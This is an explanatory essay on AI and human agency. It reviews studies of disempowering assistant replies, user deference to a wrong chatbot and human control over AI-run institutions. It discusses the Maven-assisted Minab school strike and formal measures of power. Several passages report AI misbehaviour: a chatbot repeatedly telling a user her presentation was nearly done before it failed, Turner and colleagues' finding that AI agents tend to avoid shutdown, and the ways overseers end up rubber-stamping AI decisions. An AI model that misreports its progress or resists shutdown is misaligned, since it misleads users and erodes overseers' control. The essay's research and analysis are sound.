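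Developers use ratings like these to train assistants, so the finding suggests that training could reward disempowering replies. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which is used in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. This is less alarming than the approval figures, but it also means that using the preference model didn't make such replies less likely to be chosen. The approval figures also don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

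The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not establish the cause. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also have made fewer basic errors, leaving fewer complaints about bad code in the sample and making personal conversations a larger share of it.

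### Whether assistants support their users' agency

Sharma and colleagues rated exchanges, which depend as much on the user as on the assistant. *HumanAgencyBench* isolates the assistant's part by sending every assistant the same messages from simulated users. One AI model wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each of six behaviours, and an automated process selected 500 from each set. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies of 25 assistants by deducting points for specified faults.

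| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but omits something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes, against something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
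| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem but not for the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they had the lowest score of any developer on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%, against 56.2% for Meta's). They were more likely to steer the palindrome lover towards the money. Newer models did not consistently score higher. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

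The scores depend on contestable views about what supports agency. When a user asks the assistant to decide whether she should quit her job, a typical reply expresses hesitation and then recommends something, which lowers its score. On Sharma and colleagues' definition, though, her deferring is not a loss in itself. Ordinary people also disagree about such replies. When 468 of them assessed 900 replies, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3 model's assessments agreed better with their average (0.58), which supports using it as a judge but doesn't show whose assessments are right.

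The benchmark is not meant to be treated as an objective measure of agency. Each test is a single message in English, with no real user involved. A low score therefore identifies AI behaviour that might weaken people's agency, but does not show that anyone's agency has weakened.

### Following an assistant that is wrong

Experiments can establish cause, at least within a single session. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

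In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

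Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot still did slightly better than people without it, at about 51%, although it was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

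The participants' confidence is harder to defend. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them a 30-second limit. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The experiments measured whether people used their own judgment, and the effect of money and feedback suggests that many were still able to check the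 chatbot's answers when they had a reason to.

### People who feel more capable

People who use AI every day often say that it has increased their agency. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the work. Participants kept video diaries and then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices.

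The researchers define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and they recorded how much agency people felt they had. Participants described five kinds of gains: completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. One man fixed a door after ChatGPT identified a part from a photograph. A parent in Singapore, whom the paper calls Koh, learned enough about autism services to judge whether their son's clinicians were any good.

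Mistakes did little to discourage people from using AI. A business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80% and helped her escape a religious cult.

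Institutional gains were less common, and few participants felt more able to affect politics, the labour market or AI itself. Elsa, an actor in Germany, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The sample was small and consisted of keen users, so it can't show how common these experiences are. Interviews also can't show whether people became more capable. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time, which is a good reason for caution about self-reports.

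Most of these findings are compatible. A person can feel more capable, achieve more, and still accept wrong answers she would have caught if she had stopped to think. But the studies differ on people in difficulty. Beacock and colleagues found that participants with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains, while Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential, and more signs of actual disempowerment, in conversations with vulnerable users.

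Angela, an American participant, was juggling several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her to leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' classifier might well have flagged her conversations, because it is meant to detect those in which an assistant calls a partner toxic and tells the user to leave. Her account and the flag could both be accurate. Whether she gained or lost depends on whether the chatbot was right about her partner and whether she still endorses leaving, and neither a transcript nor an interview can fully establish either.

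### Whether losing a skill is a loss of agency

Several participants in Beacock and colleagues' study worried about what they might be losing. Travis, an American who used AI to analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb."

For Sharma and colleagues, a lost skill matters only if people need it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values, so they aren't troubled by GPS replacing navigation by the stars. Shaw and Nave also treat GPS as harmless "offloading", in which people hand over one task and go on thinking for themselves. But knowing where one is at sea is surely part of perceiving the world accurately. The loss must instead be harmless because GPS finds a ship's position at least as well as a navigator using the stars.

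If agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them, a sailor who relies on GPS has lost very little of it, because he can still reach any port he chooses. But he now depends on GPS, and would lose agency if the satellites failed or someone cut off his access. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Those doctors may serve their patients badly only when the system isn't running.

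The ability to choose a port is harder to replace. If a device chose for the sailor, he would no longer be forming his own aims, which is part of agency. Travis's mental arithmetic is more like the sailor's star charts, while Ruth's ability to weigh two jobs is more like choosing the port. Some skills, such as writing, are like both. People write to tell others what they think, but many also find out what they think by writing, so someone who always has an assistant draft her letters might lose a way of working out her own views.

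None of these four studies tested whether people had lost a skill. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, the benchmark used simulated users, Shaw and Nave observed a single session, and Beacock and colleagues relied mainly on what people told them. To test for lost skills, researchers would have to take the assistant away from people who had relied on it for a year or more, and compare how well they made decisions with how well they had made them before relying on it.

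## Judging whether people control a system

A person may know exactly what she wants and be capable of acting on it, yet have no control over the office that decides her disability benefit. Judging whether she has control requires examining the office as well as her.

A home thermostat shows what control requires. Suppose Nadia wants her bedroom at 19°C overnight. Without an aim like this, no temperature would be right or wrong. She also has to know what the heating is doing, which she can check with a thermometer. She has to understand the heating well enough to judge what to change. If she thinks that turning the dial to 25 will warm the room faster, she will wake up too hot. The dial must still be connected to the boiler, or turning it will do nothing. She has to be able to use it in time. A half-hour delay hardly affects her comfort, but it could be serious if the pipes are about to freeze.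 Finally, she has to be able to undo mistakes. She can turn the dial down if the room overheats, but that won't repair a burst pipe.

Nadia sleeps through most of this, and the thermostat decides each time to turn on the boiler. She still controls the temperature, because people can control a system without making each decision themselves.

A parliament overseeing a ministry needs the same six things. In a hypothetical ministry, AI agents decide 40,000 claims for disability benefit a week. The law gives people too ill to work a right to the benefit, and a parliamentary committee meets monthly to make sure they get it.

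| What control requires | How the committee might lack it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An aim | Members can't agree on what "too ill to work" means, so almost any result satisfies someone | Ask members to decide 50 claims before they see the agents' decisions, and compare their answers |
| Information | The agents write the reports on their own performance | Have outside auditors pick claims at random, visit the claimants and compare what they find with the reports |
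| Understanding | Members can see that refusals have risen but not why | Change one fact in a claim and ask the committee's staff to predict the new decision |
| A lever that works | Parliament amends the rules, and the agents go on deciding much as before | Apply an amendment in some districts first, and compare payments there with payments elsewhere |
| Time | The agents decide more than 170,000 claims between meetings | Compare the time it takes to find and correct an error with the time claimants can manage without the money |
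| A way to undo mistakes | The ministry has dismissed everyone who could decide a claim by hand | Reverse 100 wrong refusals and see whether the money arrives; run one office without agents for a week |

The committee needs all six. If it had perfect information but no working way to intervene, it could only watch. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives an example of the opposite problem in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. In his example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. She has enormous influence, for which there are formal measures, but she isn't particularly empowered.

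The answers may also differ by type of claim. The committee might control payments for lost limbs, where claims are easy to judge, but not payments for chronic pain.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the right to decide under the law or an organisation's rules. People have effective control when they meet the six conditions in practice. Parliament may have formal authority to change the benefit rules and dismiss the minister but still not meet most of these conditions. A civil servant who chooses which claims the minister sees may have more effective control than the minister.

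Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrates the difference with the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had much say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still bears the king's title, but the king now has almost no say in what it collects. Kulveit thinks that as AI takes over the work of government, human officials could end up in a similar position.

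The history doesn't fit his argument perfectly, because English kings didn't lose their power just by letting others do the work. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The example shows that formal authority can outlast effective control by centuries, but not that rulers lose control without a fight.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments adopted the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. They agreed on the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

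They deny that having a person "in the loop", that is, taking part in the process, is enough. That person may be able to affect only the less morally important parts of the process, or may have so little information and so few options that her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

Their account has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond both to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. If a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target, the system must register their presence or absence, and it must change its behaviour if the commander's reasons change.

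Because this condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances, a good record doesn't prove that a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that one can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understood the system. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't prevent a collision may be responsible if he failed to check his instruments before take-off. If he did everything he should have, the responsibility may lie with the engineers.

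Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, though writers disagree about whether control requires this. Peter Asaro thinks a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep meaningful control through careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures.

The theory also does not specify whose reasons the system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that these may be the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. If the ministry's agents tracked the minister's wish to save money, they would not be under parliament's control, but people who disagreed about whose reasons were relevant could disagree about whether the agents were under meaningful human control.

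Tracing can also identify a responsible person who has no control in the present. An official who signs 400 refusals a day is easy to find afterwards, even if she could not have stopped any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object to blaming her, because they think it unfair to hold people responsible who lacked the knowledge and capacity to act differently.

### Detecting rubber-stamping

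The official's signature looks the same whether she reads every refusal carefully or clicks through them. Krueger proposes "red-teaming the human overseer", which means sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do.

Approval rates are a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose the agents decide one claim in a hundred wrongly. The approval rate would be 99.2% for a reviewer who catches four-fifths of the errors and never rejects a correct decision, and 100% for one who approves everything without reading it. If an auditor mixed 50 faulty decisions into each reviewer's work, the first would catch about 40 and the second none. The first count could easily be five higher or lower by chance, but the difference would still be obvious. The auditor would also have to count how many correct decisions each reviewer rejected, since someone who rejected everything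 would catch all 50 errors.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people usually followed a chatbot's wrong advice, but they rejected it about twice as often when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. The participants were solving puzzles and weren't trained reviewers, so we can't use the results to estimate how many errors a benefits office would miss. But an official who signs 400 refusals a day may never get feedback on which ones were wrong.

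A commenter on Krueger's post pointed out that planted cases mostly reveal the kinds of failure testers expect. They can also miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. Reviewers may notice an error but not act on it because they fear liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. An auditor could find some of these failures by following each planted error until someone corrects it, instead of stopping when a reviewer flags it.

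### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for intelligence and command. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since officers could work on many at once and prepare some in advance.

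The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab was among the places hit that day. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. An Associated Press investigation and the UN mission both reached that conclusion. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

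The evidence on Maven's role is weaker because it comes mainly from unnamed people involved in the military's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended it as a target. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The military's civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

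Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision in the Minab attack. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered it. The disagreement is therefore more about how much control that person had than about whether a human formally decided.

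People also disagree about the crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), it concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and that the damage didn't come from a stray missile or an attack on the Guard compound next door. This is compatible with the account from Bloomberg's sources, since officers who believed the old record would have aimed at the building on purpose. But the mission also described the school as clearly identifiable, so it's unclear why nobody identified it.

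The Pentagon's findings might answer that question, but it hasn't published them. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The public therefore doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person saw, how long the decision took or how many of Maven's other recommendations commanders rejected that day.

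If Bloomberg's sources are right, the commanders wanted to hit military sites and could have refused any target, so they had an aim and a way to act on it. They lacked accurate information and a sound understanding of how far to trust the software, and they may have lacked time. Nobody could undo the result. The process also seems to have failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since Maven was responding to a record of the building and not to who was in it. AI wasn't the only cause. The old record could have misled officers who had never used Maven, and people made the decisions that weakened the civilian-harm team.

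Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases. The changes may improve the commanders' information, but they also add more AI judgments that commanders need to know when to doubt.

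*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Maven's part in a disputed strike in Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

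### Delegating to an AI that is on our side

People may not always lose control when they delegate. Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation". He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better in all these respects. He thinks it may become reasonable to see human decision-making as a risk, much as we would if a ten-year-old were making big decisions.

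The benefits committee shows how he could be right. Its members can't read 170,000 claims between meetings, but an AI system working for them could. It might warn them within a day that refusals of people with chronic pain had doubled, which would give the committee better information and more time to act on it.

Kulveit replied that Davidson should be clear about whom the AI is aligned to. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human will have real power over the state, and officials will just approve whatever the systems decide. If the systems serve particular people, such as the president, the country will move from a republic towards a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

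Davidson asked why the officials in charge wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people. Kulveit would probably answer the first question by saying that large institutions already have their own interests, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. This is plausible for many ministries, but it doesn't show that a determined president or chief executive couldn't change an AI system's instructions.

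They also seem to want different things from control. Davidson writes that what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. An AI government could meet that standard even if nobody could correct it. Its citizens would then be like Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to do what they were going to do anyway. Delegating to an AI increases people's control only if they can still overrule it, and can find out when they need to without relying on what it tells them.

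### Switching off one AI and steering all of them

A country might be unable to control what the AI agents in it do together, even if every agent has an off switch that always works.

Ten banks might use agents that make loans so fast that all ten banks worry about a crash. Each would be safer if they all slowed down, but the first to switch off its agents would lose its customers to the other nine. Davidson thinks leading AI companies and states could solve problems like this because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. They would still have to agree on how much each should give up, and there may be no obviously fair answer.

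Switching off an agent may also do too much harm. If the ministry has no staff left who can decide claims, stopping the agents would leave disabled people without money. And parliament wants the agents to decide differently, but an off switch can only stop them.

Even if commanders had properly judged each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war, they wouldn't have settled whether striking so many would win it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address that question, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

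Societies lacked full control over their institutions long before AI. For example, most citizens of a democracy might want a company to shut down a data centre but be unable to force it to, because the law protects the company. A large enough majority in the legislature could still change the law. To show that AI has reduced a society's control, one would have to compare the control it has now with the imperfect control it had before AI.

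### Control by permission

Nadia could pass every check of whether she controls her thermostat and still depend on her landlord's goodwill. Suppose he can override the heating from his phone, but he likes her and has never done it.

In Pettit's theory, the landlord dominates her anyway. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests, as the other sees them. Pettit holds that people are not free if anyone has this power over them, even if that person never uses it.

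The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the theory to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every area. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make superintelligent AI friendly. Sparrow argues that people living under a friendly superintelligence would still be like pets with a kind owner. They would get what they wanted only as long as the AI allowed it, and they would have good reason to flatter it.

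Sparrow rejects the objection that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge how it is used and, if they aren't convinced, stop it. Citizens can do this to a government, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow assumes, as much of the literature does, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to stop it. His argument therefore has much less force against an AI that people could still switch off or replace.

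Developers might instead try to build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow thinks this isn't enough as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that people would remain free if the AI's design prevented it from acting against their interests. But he doubts anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he warns that an AI with a fixed idea of people's interests would be dangerous if that idea was wrong.

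Whether domination is also a loss of control depends on what counts as reliable influence. Nadia's influence over the heating is reliable in the sense that she gets 19°C every night, but not in the sense that she would still get it if her landlord changed his mind. The first sense may be enough for a rented flat, since she could complain to a tribunal or move out, but people living under the AI that Sparrow describes could do neither.

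## Measuring influence over outcomes

Control requires influence, and the obvious test for influence is whether the outcome would have been different if people had acted differently. Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to keep to the right, fails this counterfactual test because they would have done so without him. An official who signs benefit refusals also fails it if the software sends any refusal she won't sign to a colleague who signs everything.

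The test goes wrong when other causes would have produced the same outcome anyway. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched, he would still have won 10–1, so on this test none of the eleven influenced the result. In another example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so on this test Suzy's throw made no difference.

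The eleven voters pass the test as a group, since the candidate would have lost if they had all opposed him. People may therefore have a lot of influence together even if none has any alone. But grouping people doesn't help when a person and a machine duplicate each other's work. Suppose an official and an automated check both reject a fraudulent claim, and either rejection would have stopped the payment. The official fails the test, although she would have caught the fraud if the software had missed it.

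### Decisive votes

One solution is to apply the test to every way a vote could go, not just the way it went. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, does this for voters who may have different numbers of votes. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Three coalitions can pass it.

| Who supports the motion | Votes | Who could defeat it by withdrawing |
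|---|---|---|
| Holders of 50 and 49 | 99 | Either of them |
| Holders of 50 and 1 | 51 | Either of them |
| All three | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

A voter's index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of winning coalitions that would lose without voter $i$. The holder of 50 is decisive three times and the other two once each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The holder of 49 votes has no more power than the holder of 1. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) also counts the losing coalitions that a voter could turn into winning ones by joining, which doubles every count and leaves the shares the same.

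Voting power depends on the quota as well as on the votes (*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, 2019). If the motion needed 52 votes, it could pass only if both large shareholders supported it. They would each have half the power, and the holder of 1 would lose all of hers, even though she could still vote.

The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, treats every order in which voters might join a coalition as equally likely, and gives the three shareholders 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Neither index accounts for who usually agrees with whom. If the two large shareholders were sisters who always voted together, the third would never decide anything, even with a quota of 51. Both indices are therefore better for judging a voting rule than for estimating a particular voter's actual influence.

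### Responsibility for a result

Chockler and Halpern start from the vote that actually took place. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her action to become decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch to make the result 6–5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each of the six has a responsibility of 1. Someone whose action wasn't a cause at all gets 0. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because Billy would have had to hold on to his rock for her throw to be decisive. Billy's is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. The official who rejected the fraudulent claim alongside the software gets 1/2, which seems fairer than nothing.

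Degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a total. The six winning voters in a 6–5 election have a combined responsibility of 6, and the five losers have none, although all eleven had equal voting power. Something like the Banzhaf index is needed to show that people could have affected a decision, and something like degree of responsibility to show that they did. Neither measure depends on whether people wanted the result. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that degree of responsibility ignores intentions and how good the outcome was.

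### The number of results within reach

Most of what people do isn't voting. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a more general measure, which they called empowerment. They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from information theory, where it means the most information that a sender can get through a channel such as a telephone line. Here, the channel runs from a person's actions to the later state of the world:

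$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

$A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state, and $I$ is their mutual information, or how much one learns about the state by knowing the action. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, $p(a)$, so empowerment depends on what people could do rather than what they actually do.

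If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. A panel with eight buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, gives its user $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If someone else always resets the panel to the same lamp, the user can still press any button but has 0 bits, because every button leads to the same state. A town council would be in this position if a ministry reversed everything it did.

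The answer depends on how far ahead we look. If the reset takes a minute, she has 3 bits of empowerment over ten seconds and none over an hour. It also depends on which states we treat as different. If four of the lamps are red and four are green, and we record only the colour, she has 1 bit instead of 3. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), this sensitivity to how we represent the world is an open problem for systems that maximise empowerment.

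The same calculation can measure how much an agent's surroundings influence the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) calls this influence plasticity and proves that it equals the empowerment of the surroundings. One could therefore use a single measure for a person's influence on an AI assistant and for the assistant's influence on that person. The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

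### The value of having options

Empowerment counts outcomes that nobody would want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper proves that in many environments, most goals give an AI agent reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The paper's measure, written as POWER, can also be applied to people.

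They represent a goal by a reward function $R$, which gives every state of the world a number. POWER is roughly how well someone could do from state $s$ by acting as well as possible, averaged over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the largest total reward she could collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because she can't change where she starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

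Suppose each lamp on the panel stays lit forever once someone chooses it, and its value to the user is a random number between 0 and 1. With only one possible lamp, she can expect a value of 1/2. With two, she can choose the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average, and with eight she can expect 8/9. If someone always resets the panel to the same lamp, her expected value falls back to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because it doesn't require an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. But POWER requires a choice of which goals to consider. If the only goal considered is to reach a dead end, an agent has the most POWER when it is stuck there.

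### A remote control with no labels

Krueger's remote control for the universe, which comes with no explanation of its buttons, is a hard test for these measures. Suppose it has a million buttons, each with a different and permanent result, and its owner may press only one of them, once. She has about 20 bits of empowerment and a POWER of almost 1, the same as if every button were labeled. This is because POWER assumes she takes the best action for each goal, which here means pressing the right button, whether or not she knows which one that is.

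Turner and colleagues recognise this problem. Some choice of lottery ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. They offer a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible choice with the best one the agent knows how to make. The owner of the remote can only press at random, so on this version her POWER is 1/2, the same as if she had no choice at all.

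The two measures for voting also don't account for what a person knows. A voter who can't read the ballot paper has as much voting power as one who can. If the owner presses a button and a star explodes, her degree of responsibility is 1, whatever she knew. Chockler and Halpern handle ignorance by defining a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility she should have expected given what she knew. If she thought each of the million buttons was equally likely to destroy the star, her degree of blame is one in a million.

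Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build knowledge into their measure from the start. For every goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate $C_g$, the chance that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate relies on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Her individual power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

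where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that one reliable option counts for more than two unreliable ones. They suggest setting it to 2. A goal that is already met counts as achieved, so power never falls below 0.

| Measure | Remote with labels | Remote without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | About 20 bits | About 20 bits |
| POWER, best possible choice | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| POWER, best choice she knows of | Almost 1 | 1/2 |
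| Individual power | About 20 bits | Almost 0 bits |

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that someone can achieve her goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) imagine an assistant that can give someone either of two interfaces for three steps. With the first, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, which gives her $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment, but no switch affects any of her four possible goals. With the second, she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories and only $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the first interface.

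Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a scrambled interface. A person has two possible goals, and the working version achieves the one she is pursuing 90% of the time. The scrambled version swaps the results of pursuing each goal, so she never succeeds. An observer could still learn as much about her goal from the outcome as with the working version (0.9 bits in both cases), because the outcome still depends on her goal. The father in Dahl's example, whose son goes swimming whenever asked to mow the lawn, is in a similar position.

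Both examples are deliberately extreme. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated environments at random, without useless switches or scrambling, situations with more empowerment also tended to be better for achieving goals. But the relationship was far from perfect, and it weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

### Training AI to empower people

The choice of measure matters in practice because some researchers want AI systems to pursue human empowerment as an objective. An assistant with this objective could help people by giving them more influence over what happens next, without having to work out what they want.

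Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried this with coding assistants. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable code, so they trained an assistant to complete code only as far as a language model could readily predict it and leave the next choice to the programmer. With simulated programmers, this raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant.

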